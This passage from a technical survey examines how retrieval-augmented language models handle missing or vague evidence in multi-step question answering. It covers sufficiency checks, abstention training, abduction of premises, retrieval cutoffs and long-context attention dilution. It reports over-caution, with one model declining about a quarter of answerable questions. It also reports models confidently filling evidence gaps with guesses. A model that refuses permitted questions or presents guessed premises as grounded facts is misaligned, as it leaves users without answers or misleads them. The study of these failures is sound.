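The same is true of newer models. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues later expanded their collection to 423 questions from four datasets, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 34 wrong when it had to search. They then gave it the relevant documents for those 34 questions, with no search tool, and it answered 32 correctly. It might have got some of those right on a second attempt anyway, but most of its errors seem to have happened because it hadn't found or read the evidence.

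### A correct answer needs less than a complete explanation

The share of questions for which a system gives a complete, grounded explanation can't exceed its full-set recall, the share for which it retrieves every premise needed, as long as recall also counts alternative sets of premises that would work. Full-set recall predicts the accuracy of short answers only loosely. A question can contain more conditions than a system needs to identify the answer, so the system can sometimes answer correctly with evidence missing, even without relying on what it remembers from training.

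One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for a film that fits six clues, including that it came out in or before 2023, that one of its characters is inspired by an honest police officer, and that it is based on a book whose author was born between 1960 and 1980. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found no document in the ClimbMix corpus that gives the author's date of birth. The other five clues are enough to identify the film, *12th Fail*, so an agent using this corpus could answer correctly. But it could not show that the film fits all six clues, however many documents it retrieved.

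ClimbMix had enough evidence to determine the answer to 326 of the 830 questions, or 39 percent. Only 65 questions, or 8 percent of the total, also passed the next check, which required support for every clue.

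## What models write when part of the evidence is missing

A retriever gives no warning when it misses a fact needed to answer a question. The model can then decline to answer or fill the gap with a remembered fact, a guess or an invention. Models often fill the gap, and the result can read exactly like a fully supported answer.

### Relevance and sufficient context

A passage is relevant if it is about the same things as the question. The sentences about the clock and the Skarn are relevant to the river question, but they don't answer it without the sentence about where Tarn worked.

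Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turned this distinction into a definition. For a question *Q* and retrieved text *C*,

$$C\text{ is sufficient for }Q\iff\text{there is an }A'\text{ that plausibly answers }Q\text{ given }C.$$

"Plausibly" means that *A'* is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it without knowing that answer. But false text can count as sufficient. If a sentence wrongly placed Tarn's workshop in another town, the text could still lead to a river.

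A reader may combine facts from the text but may not add a connection that the text lacks. For example, the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born. Text that allows several answers is insufficient unless it also helps the reader choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a mention of Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille shows that it is France.

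Whether passages contain enough evidence to answer a question depends on the whole set. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) discusses a question about the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is in a paragraph about Shirley Temple, who played the role but is not named in the question. A filter that judges each paragraph separately could easily reject that paragraph.

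Searching the text for the expected words is not a reliable test either. The sentence about the Skarn contains the word "Velby", but it doesn't show that Tarn worked there. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), a classifier trained to predict whether a needed fact was present was 8.9 percentage points less accurate with training labels from word matching than with labels from a language model's judgement.

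### What the models of 2024 did

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their accompanying text by hand. The text was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. They then tested five models:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
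| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Each question with insufficient text counts for almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate was more than ten times higher on these questions than on those with sufficient text.

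For a larger test, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the text as sufficient or insufficient. Given one worked example, it had agreed with 93 percent of the hand labels. The test used 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of multi-step questions. When Gemini labeled the text insufficient, GPT-4o still answered 61.4 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 40.4 percent for Claude and 10.1 percent for Gemma.

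Memory probably explains many of those correct answers, and lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions explain some. Labelling errors may also contribute. Gemini labelled the text insufficient for 55.4 percent of the MuSiQue questions, although they came from the part of the dataset that its makers consider answerable. If Gemini was too strict, models will seem better at answering without the evidence than they are.

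Retrieved text also made models less likely to abstain. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1 percent without it to 52 percent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Much of that drop is desirable, since the text answers many of the questions, but the table shows that models also answer when the text lacks the answer.

### Deleting a step from newer models' evidence

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions, first with all the evidence and then without the paragraph needed for one step. Average accuracy fell from 87.4 to 65.4 percent. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text instead left accuracy at 87.3 percent. When a model had answered correctly with all the evidence, it still answered correctly about three quarters of the time after a paragraph of evidence was removed.

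To find out why, the researchers rebuilt 73 of the questions. In the original versions, models still answered correctly after 76.7 percent of deletions. This fell to 42.1 percent when the researchers replaced the people and things in the questions with invented ones and rewrote the evidence to match, so models had probably filled in many of the missing steps from memory. The researchers then added false paths that led to other answers. In the river example, this would mean adding a second clockmaker who worked in another town on another river. Models then still answered correctly after only 8.7 percent of deletions, which suggests that they had often guessed the only suitable answer in the text.

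Survival rates count abstentions and wrong answers together. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) separated them in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* for 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the 300 with sufficient evidence. Larger models did not always abstain more often when evidence was insufficient. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7 percent of those questions, compared with 40.7 percent for the smaller Qwen3-14B.

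Larger models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9 percent of questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5 and 4.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Whether a model abstains depends on how the conversation presents an earlier answer, as well as on the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on evidence that neither supported nor contradicted an earlier answer. When the conversation presented that answer as the assistant's own confident statement, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points. When a user insisted on the answer instead, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points. Some of that rise may come from the user's request to confirm a claim, which a model can refuse without judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

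### Evidence that is too general

Retrieved text can also be true and relevant but too vague. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied this in *CLADE* with questions about which disease a drug treats. Their database lists Klebsiella pneumonia for the drug moxifloxacin, but the retrieved page mentions only pneumonia. All five models they tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

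The full test had 856 multiple-choice questions, each with five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Models answered with no page, or with a page that named the exact disease, only its family, or neither. The main analysis used the 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the answer, and averaged results across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with having no page, the models chose "Not enough information to tell" 28.5 percentage points more often when the page named neither, but only 14.7 points more often when it named just the family. When they picked a disease after reading a page that named only the family, they were right 45 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 95 percent when the page named the disease.

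Different pages concern different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited 130 pages that named the exact disease, either replacing the disease with its family or deleting every sentence that mentioned it. Models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted, and answered wrongly 5.1 points more often. The other 12.3 points must have been extra correct answers, although the page no longer gave the models enough information to establish them.

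The researchers then told the models to abstain if a page named only a broad category. This raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 14.0 points on pages that named neither the category nor the exact disease, and by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. The models became more cautious without getting much better at recognising vague evidence.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem because it didn't let models give a more general answer that the evidence supported. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from 120 questions, 17.5 to 45.0 percent of the answers from family pages named the family, which the page supported. The models were all open and had at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current leading models is unknown.

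### Why readers miss the gap

Suppose the retriever misses the sentence about where Tarn worked, and the model writes, "Ilse Tarn built the Marrow Street clock in her Velby workshop, so the river is the Skarn, which supplies the town." The retrieved sentences support Tarn's role and the link between Velby and the Skarn. The Velby workshop is a guess that happens to name the right town. The guess reads as smoothly as the rest, and a reader who checks the final answer will find it correct.

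An entailment tree at least lists its premises, so a careful reader of the mosquito explanation could see that a link was missing. In ordinary prose, a model can put an unsupported premise in the middle of a sentence whose other facts are sound.

An answer can cite sources and still be wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested several commercial retrieval systems on 3,000 questions each. CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers, and 98 percent of them cited sources. Google's Gemini system gave 70, all with retrieved passages attached. It attached passages to practically every answer, so their presence didn't help readers identify the wrong ones. To find the missing evidence, a reader has to check whether the passages support each premise.

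Sometimes a model notes in its reasoning that information is missing but leaves this out of its answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with an essential premise missing, without retrieval. The models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of the questions. Reinforcement learning on such questions raised a Qwen3 reasoning model's abstention rate from 21.1 to 63.6 percent, but the trained model identified the missing information in its written reasoning in 77.8 percent of cases. It therefore identified the problem and still answered in at least 14 percent of cases.

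### Detecting the gap before the model answers

A system can check whether the retrieved text is sufficient before asking a model for an answer. This check is hard to test because incomplete evidence often differs from complete evidence in obvious ways. In IIRC, a dataset of questions with incomplete information, choosing the version of the evidence with more passages identifies the sufficient one in 89.1 percent of pairs.

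Chen, Hua and Xiao built a test that reduces some of these clues. In some pairs, they replaced a needed passage with an unhelpful one, so both versions had the same number. In others, they kept the text and changed the question to a related one that the text couldn't answer. They also used pairs from a dataset with deleted passages, where the number of passages varied so widely that it was a weak clue. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the sufficient version higher, so guessing gives 0.5.

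Their own method, RINSE, adds up three scores:

- how well the passages cover each part of the question
- whether any passage contains a likely answer
- how closely a small language model's internal state, after reading the passages together, resembles its state after reading sufficient evidence

RINSE averaged 0.837 across six datasets, compared with 0.784 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. The scoring favoured RINSE because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts and earned half a point when it gave both versions in a pair the same verdict, which happened in 26 to 57 percent of pairs. The gap was smaller on passages from two real retrievers, where RINSE scored 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.800.

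The practical benefit was modest. When RINSE decided whether each of the 12 open models should answer, the average share of questions answered on insufficient evidence fell from 63.6 to 51.1 percent. The share answered on sufficient evidence also fell, from 86.1 to 78.3 percent.

Reading a model's internal states can be a better way to detect missing evidence than asking the model. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) averaged the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B for texts that contained the answer and subtracted the average for texts that didn't. Scoring new texts along this difference gave the right decision about 83 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by less than three points on average when the difference came from another dataset. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that a small decision rule, also trained on internal states, improved the accuracy of ten models'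 choices between answering and abstaining by 12.2 points. The internal states evidently contain information about missing evidence that the models' answers don't reflect.

A sufficiency check can't be expected to catch false text, because that text may still support a definite answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Rayeed and colleagues, telling models to abstain worked when the passage was missing but failed when it was misleading.

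### Abstaining, marking the gap or searching again

A system that detects a gap can abstain, but training a model to do so is difficult. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, 400 of which had insufficient text and "I don't know" as the target answer. On the test questions, abstentions fell from 11.8 to 2.2 percent and wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from training Qwen2.5-3B on each question with four versions of the evidence: unhelpful, partial, just sufficient and more than sufficient. The model learned to abstain on 93.4 percent of the insufficient versions, but it favoured answering on only 83.3 percent of the just-sufficient ones. An existing abstention method did nearly as well when trained on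 the same data, so the paired examples, which show the model that the right response to a question can change with the evidence, probably mattered more than the new training method.

Gu and colleagues trained models to say whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. After this training, the models abstained nearly every time they identified missing information.

A system that abstains on the whole question discards any steps that the evidence supports. It can instead report those steps and mark the gap, for example by stating that Tarn built the clock and that the Skarn supplies Velby, but that nothing retrieved connects Tarn to Velby. *StepGap* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether such abstentions are justified by looking in the retrieved evidence for the fact that a step says cannot be determined.

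The system can also search again with a query based on what is missing. *SAFE* (2026) removed one needed passage and trained a second model to report the missing evidence and write a search query for it. *IterCOMP* (2026) describes a similar loop that uses a follow-up question as the new query. In its tests, GPT-4o wrote these questions well, but models in general still had difficulty naming exactly what was missing.

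### Writing the missing premise

A system can also write the missing premise by abduction, which means reasoning backwards from a conclusion to a premise that would support it. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) tested this by deleting one premise from parts of EntailmentBank trees and having its system recover the premise from the hypothesis and the remaining premises.

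One system uses a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, trained to take a conclusion and one premise and write the other premise. Given the conclusion "the clock came from Velby" and the premise "Ilse Tarn built the clock", it might write "Ilse Tarn worked only in Velby". A second model then combines the new premise with the known one and writes a conclusion. The system keeps the new premise only if this conclusion closely matches the original. The system also combines known premises into intermediate conclusions, because the missing premise may connect to one of those instead of to a known premise.

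| | Deleted premises recovered | Valid steps in the top-ranked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 39% | 52.8% |
| With checks | 14% | 87.0% |

The checks made the steps much more reliable, but they also rejected many correct premises. Both recovery rates are probably too high, because software did the counting. When people reviewed samples of the recovered premises, they accepted 68 percent of those found without checks and 82 percent of those found with them. Adjusting for this lowers the recovery rates to roughly 27 percent without checks and 11 percent with them.

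Another model wrote the missing premise directly, without a proof, and recovered it in 56 percent of cases. It still did so in 32 percent of cases without being given the hypothesis, which should have made the task impossible. It had apparently learned which kinds of fact tend to be missing from these trees, so recovering the right sentence doesn't prove that a model inferred it.

The system's checks test whether a premise leads to the conclusion, but not whether either is true. The system could start from the false statement that grass and a cow are both plants, produce a valid-looking step, and build an unsound proof on it. Proposing the hypothesis itself as the missing premise also trivially completes any proof.

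The risk is greater in question answering. Sprague and colleagues' system started from a hypothesis that the annotators had accepted as true, but a system answering a new question starts from a guess. Abduction can supply a premise that supports almost any answer. If the system guesses that the clock came from a town called Orrin, it can propose that Tarn worked only in Orrin, and that premise passes the same check.

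Lin (2025), in *Abductive Inference in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tried to reduce this risk by looking for outside support. When the retrieved text *E* seems insufficient, a model proposes several premises, and the system scores each premise *p*:

$$\text{Score}(p)=\alpha\cdot\text{Entail}(E,p)+\beta\cdot\text{Retrieve}(p)$$

The first term measures how well *p* fits the retrieved text, and the second measures how much support a further search finds for it. The constants α and β set the relative weight of the two terms. The system adds the highest-scoring premise to the retrieved text and answers from the combined text. Lin reports that this raised the F1 score on HotpotQA from 67.8 to 75.3, and the exact-match rate on EntailmentBank from 54.3 to 61.5 percent.

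These results are weak evidence. Lin's description of the test data covers neither HotpotQA nor EntailmentBank, and the paper doesn't report how much each component contributes. The human raters judged whether premises were plausible, and an invented fact can easily be plausible. Because the formula adds the terms for fit with the text and outside support, a premise that fits the text well can be selected with little or no outside support.

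A safer approach is to use the proposed premise only as a search query, much as Dalvi and colleagues suggested in 2021. Searching for "Ilse Tarn worked only in Velby" should find the missing sentence, which the system can then cite in place of the premise. If the search finds nothing, the premise is still an assumption, and the output should label it as one.

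## Retrieving more at once: higher cutoffs and larger windows

The simplest way to avoid a gap is to retrieve more text. If the retriever returns 25 sentences and ranks a needed one 30th, raising the cutoff to 30 recovers it without changing the retriever or the model. T5's window was too small for this in the EntailmentBank experiment, but the leading models of 2026 can take in about 2,000 times as much text. That allows a much higher cutoff, and a small corpus can be passed in whole, without retrieval.

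### Which evidence a higher cutoff recovers

A higher cutoff helps most when the missing evidence ranks just below the old cutoff. This is likely true of the Skarn sentence in the river question, which BM25 scores about the same as the corresponding sentence for every other town. If the corpus covers 2,000 towns, the Skarn sentence should be in the first few thousand results. At 20 tokens per sentence, a cutoff of 3,000 takes 60,000 tokens, which fits in any leading model's context window.

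The sentence "Ilse Tarn never worked outside Velby" is much harder to retrieve. BM25 gives it a score of zero, along with most of the corpus, so its rank among those sentences is arbitrary. A dense retriever may detect that it connects a person with a place, but thousands of other sentences do too. If it ranks 50,000th, a cutoff high enough to include it would fill a million-token window. A second query containing the name Ilse Tarn would probably return it in the first ten results.

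In one example from EntailmentBank, the hypothesis is that an astronaut needs the oxygen in a space suit's backpack to breathe. One of its premises, three steps down the tree, is "a human is a kind of animal". The explanation presumably needs this premise to apply a fact about animals and oxygen to the astronaut. But the hypothesis mentions neither humans nor animals, so little in its wording would lead a retriever to rank this premise above a sentence about dogs being animals.

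*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* found in its error analysis that missed premises tended to be deeper in the tree and worded less like the hypothesis than retrieved ones, and it uses the astronaut example to illustrate this. The analysis compares premises ranked in the top 25 with those ranked lower, but it doesn't show how far down the missed ones ranked or how many a cutoff of 100 would have retrieved.

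### Recall at cutoffs of 5, 100 and 1,000

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what higher cutoffs achieve. OpenAI's original BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with answers but no sources. Chen, Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model search the web for pages that supported each part of a question. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether those pages established the answer, and looked for other pages when they did not. This left 830 questions.

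To collect documents that would mislead a retriever, the researchers also had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, ran a Google search for each, and added the results to the corpus. The corpus contains 100,195 documents, with an average length of 5,179 words. Questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, which correspond to the gold evidence of earlier sections.

To test single-round retrieval, Chen and colleagues used the complete question as the query and measured evidence recall at three cutoffs:

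| Retriever | Top 5 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 6.2% | 26.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 71.8% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 12.2% | 43.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

All but BM25 are dense retrievers. The best of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, found less than one of the about six evidence documents in its top 5, about three in its top 100 and nearly five in its top 1,000. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 1,000 recovered almost three quarters of the evidence missing from the top 5. The rest ranked below the top 1 percent of the corpus.

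The returns also diminish quickly. This retriever found roughly one evidence document for every 47 it returned between ranks 6 and 100, but only about one for every 500 between ranks 101 and 1,000. Switching retrievers made a bigger difference than raising the cutoff, since BM25 found slightly less evidence in its top 1,000 documents than Qwen3-Embedding-8B found in its top five.

These are averages, but a complete explanation needs all the evidence for its question. Chen and colleagues don't report how often a retriever found all of it. If the best retriever found each document independently, it would find all the evidence for about 20 percent of questions at a cutoff of 1,000 (0.767^6.1). Misses on EntailmentBank clustered on certain questions, so the true figure here is probably higher, but it is likely to be well below 76.7 percent.

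A cutoff that works for one corpus may also fail as the corpus grows. Chen and colleagues added educational web pages until the corpus had 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's evidence recall fell from 47.7 to 37.6 percent at a cutoff of 100, and from 76.7 to 64.2 percent at 1,000, because some of the new pages ranked above the evidence. The real loss may be smaller, since nobody checked whether the new pages contained useful evidence. BM25 improved slightly, probably because a larger corpus gives a better estimate of how rare each word is.

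### Fitting long documents into the window

By Google's ratio of words to tokens, an average BrowseComp-Plus document takes 6,500 to 8,600 tokens, so a million-token window holds between 115 and 155 of them. If documents are retrieved whole, the cutoff can't go much above 100, and at 100 the best retriever found less than half of the evidence. A cutoff of 1,000 would need 6.5 to 8.6 million tokens.

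Even perfect retrieval can return more text than a smaller context window can hold. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B only the evidence documents for each question, it answered 83.3 percent correctly. In 50 of the 830 cases, it failed because the documents were too long for its window. GPT-4.1, which has a larger window, answered 93.5 percent correctly in the same test.

Truncating documents makes room for more of them. Chen and colleagues, testing search agents, passed on only the first 512 tokens of each result to save money. At that length, 1,000 documents come to 512,000 tokens and fit easily. But document-level recall overstates how much relevant material the model receives from truncated documents, since the useful passage may be in the part that was cut.

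For 86.5 percent of the questions, the answer still appeared in at least one clipped document. That figure doesn't cover the documents that support the other steps, so the share of questions with all their evidence intact is probably lower. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent, although it opened fewer than two per question. It also searched more often, 10.0 times per question instead of 8.7, which may explain some of the gain. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points, but it opened one document for every four questions.

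### The limits of a single embedding

Dense retrievers have a further limitation, which comes from compressing each document into one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a list of a given length can't serve every possible query. Suppose that a corpus has *n* documents, that each embedding has *d* numbers, and that any set of *m* documents might be the right result for some query. Suppose also that every document in the right set has to outscore every other document by at least 2γ, on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

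$$\binom{n}{m}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side is the number of different sets of *m* documents. Each set needs its own query embedding. If two query embeddings are very close together, every document gets almost the same score from both, so they can't put different sets on top by a clear margin. The embeddings therefore have to be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit into *d* dimensions.

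With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, retrieving any 100 documents from a corpus of a million requires at least 425 numbers per embedding, and retrieving any 1,000 requires at least 3,296. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The true requirements are higher than these lower bounds. For pairs of documents from a corpus of 100, the formula gives 4, but the researchers needed more than 18 numbers even when they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the test queries.

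However, the theorem explains little of the missing evidence in BrowseComp-Plus. For sets of six documents from a corpus of 100,000, the formula gives an embedding size of only 27 numbers, and the dense retrievers in the table use far more. A cutoff of 1,000 is also less strict than the theorem's condition, because the six documents can be anywhere in the top 1,000.

In practice, trained retrievers fail well before they reach the bound. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short biographies that list things a person likes. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and two biographies are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to reach a recall of 20 percent with a cutoff of 100. On a smaller version with 46 biographies, they couldn't solve the task even with a cutoff of 20, nearly half the corpus. Twelve numbers per embedding are enough for the smaller version in principle,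 so the failure must come mainly from how the models turn text into embeddings.

BM25 came close to a perfect score because the queries repeat words from the biographies. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms in the smaller version, BM25's score fell by 89 percent.

They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 biographies and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt. It answered every query correctly.

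### When the whole corpus fits

Passing in the whole corpus removes the cutoff, so full-set recall is 100 percent and the cap on complete explanations is gone. The sentence about Tarn's workplace doesn't resemble the question, but the model now reads both it and the clock sentence and can connect them.

EntailmentBank is about 220,000 tokens, small enough for a model to read in full. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of $10 per million input tokens, this costs about $2.20 per question. Testing a current model this way would show directly how much of the original failure came from retrieval.

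The documents in BrowseComp-Plus contain about 519 million words, or 650 to 865 million tokens, which would fill at least 650 windows of a million tokens each. Reading them all once at the same price would cost at least $6,500 per question.

Willison (2026) noted in March that Anthropic charged its standard rate across the full million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Google charged more for long prompts, and Google's higher rate applied above 200,000 tokens.

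Another argument for passing in more text is that strong models can ignore much of what they don't need. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this with BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people, places and objects through prose from books. Answering each question requires one, two or three of these facts. Arjmandi shortened each text to a quarter of its length in two ways: removing the middle regardless of what it contained, and removing only the irrelevant prose.

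| Model | Score on full text | Change after removing the middle | Change after removing only irrelevant prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 20% | −13.8 points | +8.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 33% | −17.5 points | +10.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 72% | −43.3 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | about 93% | −61.3 points | +1.7 points |

Removing the middle of the texts deleted at least one fact from 99 percent of them. GPT-5.5's score fell by 61 points when facts were missing, whereas irrelevant prose had lowered it by less than two. The two weaker models benefited more from shorter texts, but still lost more from missing facts than they gained when all the irrelevant prose, and nothing else, was removed. Arjmandi found a similar pattern in GraphWalks, a test of following links in a network, with a median input length of about 68,000 tokens.

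On this evidence, a designer using a strong model should prefer a cutoff that is too high to one that is too low. But the irrelevant text in BABILong is prose from books, which is easy to tell apart from a statement about who is in the kitchen. A retriever with a high cutoff returns extra documents that resemble the question, and these may be harder for a model to ignore. The BABILong texts were also at most 32,000 tokens long.

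### Finding evidence among a million tokens

Developers often advertise long windows with tests in which a model must find one odd sentence in a long text. Leading models now pass these tests at a million tokens, but they do worse on harder ones. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks.

In MRCR v2, a harder test, the model must reproduce the reply to one of several identical requests in a long conversation. With eight requests, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million, and 24.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at a million. CodingFleet, a vendor blog, lists 74.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, less than half its predecessor's score.

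These comparisons are rough because, as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) warned, developers had used different versions of MRCR for different models, and the scores above don't all cover the same lengths. The scores also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, which may do better. Still, the size of a model's window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it.

How well a model handles a long input depends on the task as much as the length. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions that require classifying and counting nearly every line of a text, and it scored 44.0 percent at 131,000 tokens. When the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries, it scored 0.1 percent at 32,000 tokens. Multi-step questions are probably easier than these tasks but harder than a simple search, because they need only a few sentences but the model has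 to recognise which ones belong together.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a model's search through its context window with dense retrieval in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They took 400 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and combined the correct document for each with 24 similar ones, for a total of 10,000 documents and about a million tokens. A system had to name the correct document for each query. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 95.0 percent with 500 documents to 16.2 percent with all 10,000, while a small dense retriever's fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent.

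At this scale, then, a model that read everything was no better than a dense retriever at picking out one document. The test is strict because it accepts only one document as the first choice, even though some of the many similar documents may also answer the query. A model that fails the test might still use the right document when writing an answer.

### How irrelevant text dilutes attention

When a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its window a weight, and these weights determine how much each one contributes to the result. This mechanism is called attention. It first gives each token *i* a score *s*, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

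$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every additional token makes the denominator larger. If the right item scores 5 points higher than each of the others, its weight is about 60 percent among 100 others but only about 1.5 percent among 10,000.

Gollapudi and colleagues observed this in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they had trained to identify the right document among 256. The first row of the table shows how often it succeeded on MS MARCO. The second shows how much of one attention layer's output came from the right document.

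| | 500 documents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right document named | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of attention output from right document | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Right document named, with a shortlist | 96.0% | 74.5% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 18.8% |
| Dense retriever | 95.5% | 75.2% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |

One remedy, the shortlist in the third row, had the model score the documents by its own attention partway through its calculation and ignore all but the best 256. This almost matched the dense retriever, but it reintroduced a cutoff inside the model. Another remedy sharpened the attention scores as the number of documents grew, and reached 16.5 percent with 10,000 documents. Storing a corpus in a form the model could attend to also took about 1,000 times as much memory as a dense index.

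The model did beat dense retrieval on LIMIT. With 10,000 biographies (about 1.7 million tokens), a version with both remedies ranked a correct biography first for 13.5 percent of queries, compared with 2.9 percent for the dense retriever. Reading can therefore find matches that embeddings miss, though 13.5 percent is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score with 46 biographies.

### Distractors that resemble the evidence

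Irrelevant text does more damage when it resembles the evidence. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled windows of 128,000 tokens with one passage that answered a question and many that did not. Some were harmless filler or random passages from Wikipedia. The rest were passages that BM25 had retrieved for the question, excluding any that contained the answer.

As the share of misleading passages rose from zero to 100 percent, accuracy fell most steeply at the start. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, suffered 58 percent of its total loss on one dataset when the first tenth of the passages became misleading. Gao and colleagues derived this pattern from the attention formula. If a misleading passage attracts *r* times as much weight as a harmless one, and *p* is the share of misleading passages in a long input, then

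$$\frac{\text{attention on the right passage at }p}{\text{attention on the right passage at }0}\approx\frac{1}{1+p\,(r-1)}.$$

When *r* is 55, making a tenth of the passages misleading cuts the attention on the right passage by 84 percent. Making the rest misleading too can remove only part of the remaining 16 percent.

A high cutoff produces this kind of input because the retriever selects documents that resemble the question. Filtering them afterwards may not help much. In the experiments, removing some of the misleading passages helped mainly by shortening the input, and accuracy recovered substantially only when almost none were left. The tests used open models with at most 80 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may cope better.

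*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that the more text a window holds, the more likely it is to contain a single distractor that attracts more attention than the evidence does. For the river question, that might be a sentence about a different clockmaker, which could lead the model to a wrong answer even when it has all three premises.

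### Reading a long input in pieces

A model can also work through a long input without attending to all of it at once. Zhang and colleagues stored the input outside the context window, as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model initially received only basic information about the input, such as its length. It then wrote code to search the text, split it into pieces and pass those pieces to a second model, and it received only what the code printed.

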